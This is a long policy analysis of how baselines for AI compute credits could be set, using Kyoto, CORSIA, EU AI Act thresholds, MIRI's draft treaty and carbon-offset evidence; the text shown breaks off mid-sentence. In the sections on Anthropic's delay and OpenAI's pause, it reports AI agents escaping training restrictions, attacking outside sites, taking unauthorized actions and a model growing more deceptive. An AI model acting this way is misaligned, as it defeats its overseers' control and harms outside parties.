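The best-known base year is 1990, which the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 used for most industrialised countries. Each country received emission allowances for 2008 to 2012, calculated as a percentage of its base-year emissions, and could sell any it didn't need. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level. Their emissions were already far below it, because much of their heavy industry had collapsed along with the Soviet Union.

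Russia received allowances for about 16.6 billion tonnes over the five years and emitted roughly 11 billion. The surplus across all countries with targets was around 13 billion tonnes, nearly three years of the EU's emissions at the time. Most of it belonged to former Soviet bloc countries. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because almost none of it resulted from climate policy.

Negotiators in 1997 could see that Russian emissions had fallen, so the generous base year wasn't simply a forecasting error. It was one of the concessions they made to bring Russia into the treaty, which couldn't enter into force without Russia after the United States withdrew. An international limit on AI compute would probably involve similar bargaining, and a country whose developers had been inefficient would have good reason to argue for an early base year.

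Japan and several European governments bought some of the surplus, but sellers had far more than buyers wanted. The rules allowed countries to carry much of the rest into the next period. To correct this, governments agreed in 2012 that a country whose allowances for 2013 to 2020 exceeded its average emissions in 2008 to 2010 would have to cancel the difference. In effect, they replaced the old reference with a newer one for any country with a surplus. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

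Russia's emissions fell by about a third in roughly two decades. If AI efficiency tripled every year, a baseline that a regulator took eight years to correct would by then be more than 6,000 times too high.

### An airline baseline and the pandemic

Aviation had the opposite problem, a base year that was too low. Under CORSIA, a scheme run by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, airlines must buy offsets when emissions from international flights exceed a baseline. When ICAO adopted the scheme in 2016, it planned to set the baseline at average emissions for 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020.

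If 2019 emissions were 100 and 2020 emissions were 40, the planned baseline would have been their average, 70, and airlines would have had to pay for offsets for returning to 2019 levels. In June 2020, ICAO's governing council dropped 2020 from the baseline for the pilot phase (2021 to 2023), which raised the baseline to 100. Emissions stayed below that level throughout the pilot phase, so airlines owed no offsets. In 2022, ICAO set the baseline from 2024 onwards at 85% of 2019 emissions. If emissions return to 100, airlines must offset 15 units, compared with 30 under the original plan and none under the pilot-phase rule.

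Dropping 2020 was defensible because the year was such an outlier. But the change shows that a base year is hard to change only as long as the industry accepts it.

An AI developer can have an unusual year even without a pandemic, because its compute use is uneven. It may train a flagship model in one year and mostly run experiments in the next, so a single base year might miss its largest run. In another industry, averaging several years would smooth out this variation. In the running example, however, the oldest year dominates the average for year 0 and the two years before it, which is 433 units per task.

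### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

No AI law uses a base year to award credits, but some limits refer to a fixed amount of compute, which becomes outdated just as a base year does. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but the compute threshold dates from 2023.

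The drafters expected the threshold to become outdated. Paragraph 3 of *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might make this necessary. The Commission would do so through a delegated act, which it can adopt without passing a new law, although Parliament and the member states can object. Paragraph 3 contains no schedule or formula, and it leaves open whether better algorithms should raise or lower the threshold.

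A threshold set at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 could reasonably be lowered or raised three years later, depending on its aim. If the aim is to catch every model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, the threshold should fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is all such a model needs after three years of threefold annual efficiency gains. If the aim is to catch models at the frontier, and the largest training runs have kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the threshold should rise to between 6.4 × 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 1,700 times the lower figure.

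The lower figure would also be close to the threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts models as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if they can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. After one more year of threefold progress, the adjusted threshold for the most advanced models would be 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and almost every general-purpose model would face the strictest rules.

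The Act's own definition supports raising the threshold. It compares models with each other, and an algorithmic improvement that all developers adopt doesn't change which models are the most advanced. Erben and colleagues also recommend raising it, for more practical reasons. They think efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while society's growing ability to cope with AI and the regulator's limited staff are reasons to raise it. On balance they would raise it to 10²⁶, so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would review the threshold twice a year, and suggest that it could follow the largest known training runs.

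Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states that September. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July, but the consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. In August, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. As of early December, no delegated act appears to have changed the threshold.

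The delay has been less harmful than it would be in a crediting scheme. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, and the European Commission can then release the developer from the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a powerful model that stays below the threshold. These corrections are possible because the threshold only determines which duties apply. If 10²⁵ were the baseline for a credit, every year of delay would create permits to compute, and developers would have used or sold many of them before the Commission acted.

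The threshold's measure of compute is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training used to account for 90% to 99% of training compute, so counting it gave a fair guide to capability. Developers now also spend heavily on distillation, generating training data and teaching models to reason, and regulators' rules often leave this work out. The European Commission has said that it could add thresholds as well as change the existing one. Additional thresholds might help, since changing the number alone would not make the count complete.

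### A draft treaty that freezes methods too

One way to keep a fixed reference from becoming outdated is to stop methods from improving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed this in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring by inspectors, while smaller runs would need neither. Developers could keep using existing models trained above the 10²⁴ limit, but any further training of them would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

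The limit is far below the frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's staff would prefer to limit capability directly, but people can only measure a model's capabilities after training it, when it may be too late, whereas they know the compute beforehand. The staff acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and treat this as a reason to set a low limit.

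MIRI also allowed for the limit becoming less strict before the treaty takes effect. It assumed a delay of one to two years, with the compute needed for a given capability falling threefold each year, and suspected that the recent fall had been much faster. At the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty took effect would match one of 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP using 2025 methods. By MIRI's estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The limit might therefore be less strict when it takes effect than its FLOP figure suggests.

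After that, the treaty relies on keeping methods fixed. It would restrict research into better algorithms and limit monitored runs to techniques on an approved list. The list would cover a model's architecture, the training algorithm, and how developers select and generate data and divide work among chips. It wouldn't cover prompting, which doesn't change the model's parameters. An unfamiliar technique in a monitored run would also be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

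The list is meant to stop effective compute from growing faster than the number of operations, so that a fixed number of operations keeps corresponding to the same effective compute. Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on operations alone would last only a few years, because the cluster inspectors had to find would shrink threefold every year until ordinary consumer machines became dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to almost two years of average progress.

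By MIRI's own figures, the treaty's compute limits depend heavily on its research ban. The treaty would let people own up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Such a cluster would have to run continuously for 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI thinks might attract attention. If secret research made methods three times as efficient, the cluster could build an equally capable model in 243 days, and after a second threefold gain, in 81. The approved list also doesn't apply below 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the limit. If efficiency tripled each year, an unmonitored run of that size would match a 10²⁴ FLOP run with the original methods after a little over four years. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, it would take about two and a half years.

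The treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds in response. Its director could do so immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. That seems quick enough for an emergency, but it would be an unreliable way to make the routine yearly cuts that progress would require if the research ban failed.

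The draft contains no efficiency credits, and a developer that invented a better method couldn't use it in a monitored run. But the draft does show what would make a fixed base year accurate. If the typical developer still needed 100 units in year 2, one that needed 90 would earn 10 credits, all reflecting its lead over the typical developer. It could get that lead only by using approved techniques better. The technical body can add techniques to the list, but each addition would bring back the measurement problem. If it approved a method with a threefold gain without changing the limit, developers could train models that previously took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the body would have to know the size of the gain before approving the method.

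## Counterfactual scenarios built for one developer

MIRI's draft treaty would keep a fixed reference accurate by freezing everyone's methods. A regulator that lets methods improve can instead estimate how much computing a particular developer would have used this year without the scheme. The running example assumed 12 units. Estimating the figure requires a scenario of what the developer would have done without the scheme.

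### Building the scenario

Suppose the developer plans to carry out the training task seven times in year 2. An evaluator works out which methods it would have had by then, including its own earlier improvements and anything its rivals had published. With those methods, each run takes 12 units, so the plan needs 84. Experiments and answering users take up most of the developer's chips, which leaves 60 units for training, enough for five runs. The evaluator also considers expected demand, because more users would leave fewer chips for training and too few customers would make some runs pointless. If demand justifies all five runs, the baseline is 60 units. At the end of the year, the evaluator finds that the developer carried out four runs of 10 units each, using 40 units in total, 20 fewer than its baseline.

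Checking a plan against the available chips can change the baseline a lot. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that such a run takes at least 200,000 chips for months, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. If 44% of them were serving users, as one estimate suggests, the run would have used about 70% of the rest. GPT-5 ended up using less pre-training compute than its predecessor. An evaluator who had accepted 10²⁷ FLOP as the baseline would have rewarded OpenAI for skipping a run it barely had enough chips to do.

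The number of chips a developer would have had is also uncertain. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time it takes to build. On current trends OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push this back to around 2035. A scenario based on the trend alone would therefore overstate how many chips the developer would have had, though Epoch AI notes that the delay affects a developer's total stock of computing more than the size of its training runs.

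If the chips arrive late, the evaluator has to decide whether to change the scenario. Suppose the delay leaves room for only 48 units of training, or four runs of 12. Under the original baseline of 60, the developer still earns 20 credits, 12 of them because its supplier was late. A sensible rule is to update the scenario for whatever the developer doesn't control, such as deliveries, demand and other people's published methods. But then the developer doesn't know its baseline when it decides what to invest in. It may also have more control than it admits, since it can cancel an order and report a shortage.

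### Less computing per run, or fewer runs

The baseline of 60 units is the product of two estimates, the 12 units each run would have needed and the five runs the developer would have done. The table separates these estimates for the developer above and for one that expands instead.

| Outcome | Runs | Units per run | Total use | Saved by using 2 fewer units per run | Saved by doing fewer runs, at 12 units each |
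| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the scheme | 5 | 12 | 60 | – | – |
| Developer does less | 4 | 10 | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| Developer expands | 8 | 10 | 80 | 16 | −36 |

A credit for efficiency should reward only the saving per run, which is 8 units for the developer that cancelled a run. If the regulator credits all 20 units, most of the credit is for the cancelled run, which the developer may have dropped because the project was going badly.

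The expanding developer saves 16 units on the runs it does but uses 20 more than its baseline. Whether it deserves credit depends on why it did three extra runs. If it would have done eight runs anyway, it would have used 96 units without the scheme, so the scheme saved 16. If the extra runs became worthwhile only because the scheme made each run cheaper, the scheme raised its use by 20 units. A regulator that credits only efficiency therefore still has to estimate how much work the developer would have done without the scheme.

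### Four ways to estimate what would have happened

The easiest source to obtain is the developer's own plan. To rely on it, a regulator needs the plan to be dated and written for some other purpose, and needs a record of how the developer's earlier plans turned out. If past runs used only 80% of the computing the developer had planned, the regulator could scale the 60 units down to 48.

AI developers' plans change often, though, and outsiders may not learn what happened instead. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes how Anthropic announced in 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest model, later that year. It never did, and the promise disappeared from its website. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped, while the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished training the model and used it to produce training data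 for a smaller one. If SemiAnalysis was right, a regulator that assumed the training run had been cancelled would have credited Anthropic with saving computing power it had already used.

Another option is to rerun the task with the old training recipe. The developer would have to preserve its old code, data and settings, and a full-scale rerun would take a lot of computing. A rerun measures only the computing needed per run. It also measures the wrong recipe, because the developer would have kept improving without the scheme. In the running example, a rerun with the year-0 recipe gives 100 units, not 12. To get closer, the evaluator would have to add every method the developer would have adopted since then, which is what it is trying to find out. A rerun is more useful as an upper limit on what a developer can claim.

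Evaluators can also look at developers outside the scheme. The table shows how much computing two of them need for the same task.

| Developer | Year −1 | Year 0 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the scheme | 300 | 100 | 10 |
| Outsider A | 360 | 130 | 15 |
| Outsider B | 240 | 70 | 9 |
| Average of A and B | 300 | 100 | 12 |

An evaluator who matches the developer with a single outsider assumes that, without the scheme, the two would have improved at the same rate since year 0. Matching with A gives a baseline of 11.5 units and a credit of 1.5, while matching with B gives a baseline of 12.9 and almost twice the credit. A synthetic control avoids this choice by using a weighted average of several outsiders that resembles the developer before the scheme began. Here an equal weighting of A and B fits both earlier years exactly and gives a baseline of 12.

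But if B happened to discover a way to cut its need to 5 units, the mixture would fall to 10 and the credit to zero. Researchers test for such accidents by applying the method to each outsider in turn, as if it had joined the scheme. With five outsiders, there is a one-in-six chance that the developer in the scheme shows the largest gap even if the scheme did nothing. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 comparable outsiders. There aren't 19 frontier AI developers, and a scheme that covered all of them would leave none to compare with. The remaining outsiders would be much smaller companies, or Chinese companies short of chips. They would also copy methods that the scheme had encouraged, which would hide part of its effect.

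### The developer knows more than the regulator

The developer knows its own plans best, and it earns more credit if it exaggerates them. At the earlier price of $250,000 a credit, a developer that plans five runs but reports seven adds 24 units to its baseline, worth $6 million. Exaggerating a plan takes only a few lines in a planning document, whereas padding a base year uses compute. An exaggerated plan is also hard to disprove, because honest plans change too. The blogger thezvi has a similar worry about companies' risk reports, and doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard to game.

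A regulator might charge a fee for each unit of baseline. If the fee is less than the price of a credit, the developer still profits by exaggerating its plan. If both are $250,000, the developer pays that amount for every unit of baseline and gets it back for every unit it doesn't use, so it ends up paying $250,000 for each unit it does use, whatever plan it reported. This removes the reason to exaggerate, but it amounts to a charge on computing, which the regulator could impose without a baseline.

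### Waste gas made to order

Companies can also change their behavior to earn more credit. Under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's offset scheme for countries with emission targets, Russian chemical plants earned credits for destroying two waste gases, HFC-23 and SF₆. In the baseline scenario, the plants would have released the gas. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned credits for 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and destroying a tonne of SF₆ earned credits for 23,900, so the credits could be worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas.

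Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015) that every one of these projects increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits by producing more. Suppose a plant normally produces 10 tonnes of SF₆ waste and raises this to 30. If it destroys all 30 tonnes, it receives 717,000 credits, including 478,000 for the 20 extra tonnes it made in order to destroy them. The plant releases no SF₆, but the buyers of those 478,000 credits can emit that many extra tonnes of carbon dioxide.

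In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Benedict Probst and colleagues estimated that only 16% of the credits for destroying SF₆ represented real reductions, compared with 68% for HFC-23. Kollmuss, Schneider and Vladyslav Zhezherin had earlier examined 60 Joint Implementation projects of all kinds in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (2015). They judged that 73% of the credits came from projects whose additionality was not plausible. Russia had to give up one of its own emission allowances for each credit, but this gave it little reason to be careful because it had billions of spare allowances from its 1990 base year.

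An AI developer could do the same with training runs if its baseline were generous enough. At the earlier prices, a run of 10 units costs $10 million. With a baseline of 100 units per run, it earns 90 credits worth $22.5 million, so the developer profits by $12.5 million even if the run is useless. With a baseline of 12 units, the same run earns only $500,000 in credits. Useless runs become profitable once the baseline passes 50 units. The regulator could prevent this by limiting the number of runs that can earn credit, but it would then have to estimate how many the developer would have done anyway.

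### Forests and their synthetic controls

Forest projects sell credits for deforestation they say they prevented, measured against a scenario written in advance. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023), by Thales West and co-authors, compared 26 project sites in six countries with synthetic controls, built from areas that had resembled each site but had no project. Most of the projects hadn't significantly reduced deforestation. The 18 projects with enough public information to compare credits were expected to generate up to 89 million by 2020, but West and co-authors could link only 5.4 million of these, or 6%, to additional reductions.

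Edward Mitchard and colleagues replied later that year in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. They argued that West and co-authors had made calculation errors and used unsuitable data, which led to poorly matched and unstable comparisons, and that these problems biased the study against finding that projects worked. Mitchard co-founded a company that maps forests for carbon projects, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the group's objections are specific and deserve an answer on their merits.

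Earlier evidence also suggests that such projects do some good. In *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects at reducing deforestation and degradation in the moist tropics* (2022), Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues compared 40 projects with matched areas outside them. Deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects during their first five years.

These results can be reconciled. Suppose similar forest outside a project loses 1% of its trees a year, the project loses 0.53%, and the scenario predicted 5%. The project has cut deforestation by 47%, but only about a tenth of its credits represent real reductions. Probst and colleagues, combining several evaluations, put the real share for avoided deforestation at 25%, four times West's figure.

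Verra, which runs the largest registry of voluntary carbon credits, introduced a method in 2023 that bases a project's baseline on deforestation across the wider region, so project developers no longer write their own scenarios. An AI regulator could likewise stop letting developers write theirs, but it would have far less data for comparison than forest researchers, who have satellite images of thousands of comparable plots and still disagree about which ones to use.

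### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two companies said in autumn 2026 that they had slowed down. Neither slowdown was additional in the strict sense, because no credit was on offer. If companies ever asked for credit for slowing down, a regulator would have to work out what they would otherwise have done.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei lists voluntary steps the company has taken and hopes to formalise over time.

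Anthropic measures the delay from its own November start date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw that date. A critic quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Anthropic missed its schedule and relabelled this as restraint, but offers no evidence. But Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

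A real delay may still not be fully additional, because a run can be late for several reasons at once. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and given pre-training researchers safeguard and security work. This may have made a November start harder. Whether that makes the delay less additional depends on whether the scenario begins before or after the reassignment, which was itself a safety measure. Anthropic had also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap with plans to harden its systems against theft, so it may have intended to do some of the security work anyway, though not necessarily to delay training until the work was done.

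According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for part of the delay, though by no means all of it. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but has since put further frontier releases on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.

For a compute budget, the main difficulty is that a postponed run still uses compute later. Suppose a run uses 60 units evenly over twelve weeks and was due to start six weeks before the end of the year. Moving it to January saves 30 units this year and adds 30 next year, so a credit for the first 30 would be permanent even though the saving was temporary. If the developer used the idle chips for other work in the meantime, it would save nothing. Methods also improve while a developer waits. If efficiency triples each year,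 six weeks of progress makes each operation about 14% more productive, so the delayed run could produce a slightly better model with the same compute.

A costly delay is more likely to be additional, since the company would have had little other reason for it. The evidence about cost is mixed. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and the prospectus warned investors that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow the company relative to its rivals. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which doesn't look like a response to a costly setback. Tech Trenches notes, however, that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its stock indexes.

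Outsiders would need to see a dated plan from before the decision, and evidence that the data, code and chips would have been ready in November, to call the six weeks additional. They would also need to know what the chips did instead and whether the January run is larger than the one it replaced. The evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and someone in that position could have checked the plan. But thezvi reports that AI companies haven't given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

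### OpenAI's September pause

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent meant to work offline got around its restrictions during training on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most powerful models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

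The implied baseline, that the runs would otherwise have continued without a break, is too generous. A company that cared only about its own security would also have stopped a run after its agent broke out, at least until it had fixed the flaw. If the fix took four days and the pause lasted twenty, only sixteen days could be additional. The stated scope also allowed OpenAI to keep working on less powerful models and to use the most powerful ones without tools.

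OpenAI had given a fuller account of an earlier pause, which followed an attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company held back its largest planned run for longer but continued smaller-scale training. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because OpenAI had delayed the run but not cancelled it, a credit for the run's full compute would have been a mistake.

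The cause of the summer slowdown is also hard to identify. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow development of Astra, a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although the attack had made them more urgent. Fortune (2026) also reports that some people in the industry credited an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. A regulator offering credit would have to separate its own influence from these other possible causes.

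If the framework already required the slowdown, a credit would arguably have added nothing. But a company can rewrite its own rules. OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to let it relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones (Rodriguez, 2026, 80,000 Hours podcast). Keeping to a rule under competitive pressure is therefore some evidence of restraint, though not evidence that a credit would have caused that restraint.

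At the end of September, OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This was a separate decision about a different model from the one involved in the September incident. Cancelling a release can't recover the computing already used for training, but it may avoid some of the computing needed to serve users. OpenAI could also have had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers might not have wanted it.

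The new safeguards also use computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. If monitored inference makes up half of a 10-unit run, monitoring raises the total to 11 units and cuts the developer's credit from 2 units to 1. A crediting scheme should leave this extra computing out of the comparison, or it would penalise developers for monitoring their models more closely.

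For the September pause, outsiders would need each run's pre-incident schedule and computing budget, and records showing whether OpenAI later shortened the runs or made up the lost time. Even complete records from OpenAI wouldn't show how its rivals responded. Rodriguez notes that a company that pauses for a month lets its competitors get about a month ahead. If they use that lead to win its customers, some of the computing it saves may move to them.

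## Baselines set by the performance of other developers

If a regulator can't work out what a developer would have done without a credit, it can use a peer benchmark, which is a baseline set from the results of the developer's rivals. In the same year, rivals read the same papers and often buy the same chips, so their efficiency already reflects most of the progress the developer would have made anyway.

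Carbon markets use peer benchmarks to hand out free allowances. The regulator multiplies a factory's output by a standard quantity of emissions per unit of output. If the standard were 1.2 allowances per tonne of steel, a steelworks that makes a million tonnes would receive 1.2 million allowances. If it emitted only 1.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, it could sell the remaining 100,000 allowances.

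### The average or the best tenth

California sets its standard at 90% of an industry's average emissions per unit, with large producers given more weight in the average, according to *Supplemental Explanation for Performance Based Measure Approach*. The EU uses a stricter standard, the average for the most efficient 10% of plants, according to López Hernández (2026) in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*.

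Suppose five developers each do the training task once in year 2 and need 9, 10, 11, 14 and 16 units. The developer in the running example needs 10. The median is 11, as before, but the two least efficient developers raise the average to 12.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Credit for the developer that needs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the five | 12 | 2 |
| 90% of the average | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Best tenth | 9 | None (it is 1 unit short) |

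With the average as the baseline, the three best developers earn a total of 6 units of credit, and the other two are 6 units short. If those two have to buy the credits they lack, total use doesn't change. If the regulator issues credits without requiring those purchases, the scheme adds 6 units to the budget. A year-0 baseline would have given the same five developers 440 units of credit.

The benchmark removes the progress that all developers made, but it can't show that the remaining 2 units are additional, because the developer might have been ahead of its rivals anyway.

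### Five companies are not many

The EU's benchmark, based on the best tenth of plants, works tolerably for industries with many plants, but even there the best tenth can be small. In López Hernández's example, only the five most efficient hydrogen producers qualified for their full allocation. Some Californian industries had only one plant. *New and Modified Product-Based Benchmarks*, from the state's air regulator, CARB, lists one iron foundry and one maker of aluminium billets. A benchmark based on one plant's average reflects only that plant's own past performance, so it has all the problems of a base year.

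Bornstein and Bedi describe frontier AI as an oligopoly. With ten or fewer developers, the best tenth is one company. That company is its own benchmark, so it can never earn a credit. An average baseline has a milder version of this problem. If the developer in the example cuts its need from 10 units to 5, the average falls from 12 to 11, and the developer gains only 4 more credits for saving 5 units. The regulator can avoid this by averaging only the other four developers, which gives a baseline of 12.5.

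The choice of peers matters more. If the regulator leaves out the two laggards because they are not at the frontier, the average is 10 and the developer earns no credit. If it adds a sixth company that needs 30 units, the average is 15 and the credit is 5. Weighting by output, as California does, limits the influence of small, wasteful companies, but the regulator still has to decide whether to count developers with far fewer chips, or foreign developers whose figures it can't check.

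Developers could also collude. Each extra unit that a laggard reports raises the average by 0.2 and gives the three leaders 0.6 credits between them, worth $150,000 at the earlier price. Wasting a real unit would lose money because it costs $1 million, but falsely reporting one costs almost nothing. A good reason to charge laggards for their shortfall is that they would then lose more from each extra unit than the leaders gain. Even then, all five could agree to adopt a new method slowly, and none would lose credits to the others.

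Publishing the average also reveals confidential information about developers' efficiency. If there are only two developers, each can calculate the other's efficiency exactly from the average and its own figure. An average baseline also gives developers less reason to share their methods. If the developer that needs 10 units helped the two less efficient developers reach 10, the average would fall to 10 and that developer would lose its credit. A regulator that wants to save electricity should worry about reduced sharing, but one that wants to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities might welcome it.

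### Out-of-date and negotiated benchmarks

A peer benchmark removes the field's progress from a developer's credit only if the regulator measures everyone at the same time and updates the benchmark quickly. If the field's efficiency triples each year, a three-month-old average would be 15.8 units instead of 12, and the developer's credit would be 5.8 instead of 2. With a year-old average, the credit would be 26.

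Carbon regulators are much slower than that. The EU's benchmarks for 2026 to 2030 rely on data from 2021 and 2022. The regulator extrapolates the past rate of improvement to 2027/28, but the total reduction over 20 years must be between 6% and 50%. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) shows the resulting gaps. The best tenth of plants emitted 7.2 tonnes per terajoule of heat, but the benchmark is 31.2. For newsprint, the figures are 0.018 and 0.149 tonnes per tonne of paper, so the benchmark allows about eight times what the best plants emitted. The benchmark for hot metal (molten iron) is instead stricter than the best producers' performance, since they emitted 1.360 tonnes per tonne and receive 1.248 allowances. AI developers improving threefold a year would reach the 50% maximum in less than eight months.

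The figures are also open to negotiation, even though they come from measured data. Several governments asked to freeze the old values. Makuch (2026), in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*, reports that member states approved the new values after the Commission promised to review its method and give industry more free allowances. A further proposal, summarised in the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System*, would revise the heat and fuel values again, weeks after their adoption.

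### Tomato paste and answers

A comparison between peers also needs a common product. California's principle is "one product, one benchmark", whatever a plant's technology, size or age. This is difficult to apply to tomato paste, because thicker paste takes more heat to make and a plant that sells it looks inefficient per ton. CARB's staff proposed converting all aseptic paste to an equivalent quantity with 31% tomato solids.

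Models have no equivalent of solids content. One developer's model may be better at coding and another's at translation, and a model that cost more to train may be cheaper to run. The running example avoids this problem by assuming that all developers do the same task equally well. A regulator would have to convert different models' results into one measure, and existing measures rank models differently, as the comparison of log-perplexity with benchmark scores showed.

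### Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade scheme

Bornstein and Bedi count operations as the output, which avoids comparing models. They published their proposal in January 2026 and revised it in May. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists it as a position paper titled *We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*.

The scheme covers only inference for customers. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computing would damage research, and they argue that inference brings in most of the revenue and causes much of the pollution. This would be new for regulators, since none of the training-compute regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares imposes a duty on inference. Regulators would need to police the boundary between customer inference and other computing, because a model also generates answers during reinforcement learning, and a company's own research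 agents run on inference too.

Every company above a set number of FLOP would have to take part. Each year it would receive

A = O × B × C

allowances for electric power. O is the company's output in FLOP. B is the benchmark, in watts per FLOP (strictly it should be joules, since a watt is a rate of energy use). C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which a regulator could raise for companies that use clean power or lower for companies that broke the rules the year before. The proposal leaves open whether B should follow California's average or the EU's best tenth.

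The allowances are free because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay. A company can sell allowances it doesn't need or bank them for later years, but it faces harsh penalties if it exceeds its allowances. If a company's own chips use E watts per FLOP, its allowances cover F = A/E operations. Banked allowances therefore become more valuable as chips improve. If E halves in two years, an allowance saved today will then cover twice as many operations.

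Bornstein and Bedi hope the scheme will help academics and small companies by letting them sell surplus allowances. But those below the size threshold get no allowances to sell, and the companies with the most efficient chips are often the ones that can afford the newest.

### What the proof holds fixed

The paper's main theoretical claim is that the scheme provably reduces computing. In its model, a company that uses x FLOP a year suffers a performance loss of 1/xᵏ, where k describes how quickly more computing reduces the loss, and pays a cost of a for each FLOP. The company keeps adding operations until the last one is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when k/xᵏ⁺¹ = a. Without a scheme it therefore uses

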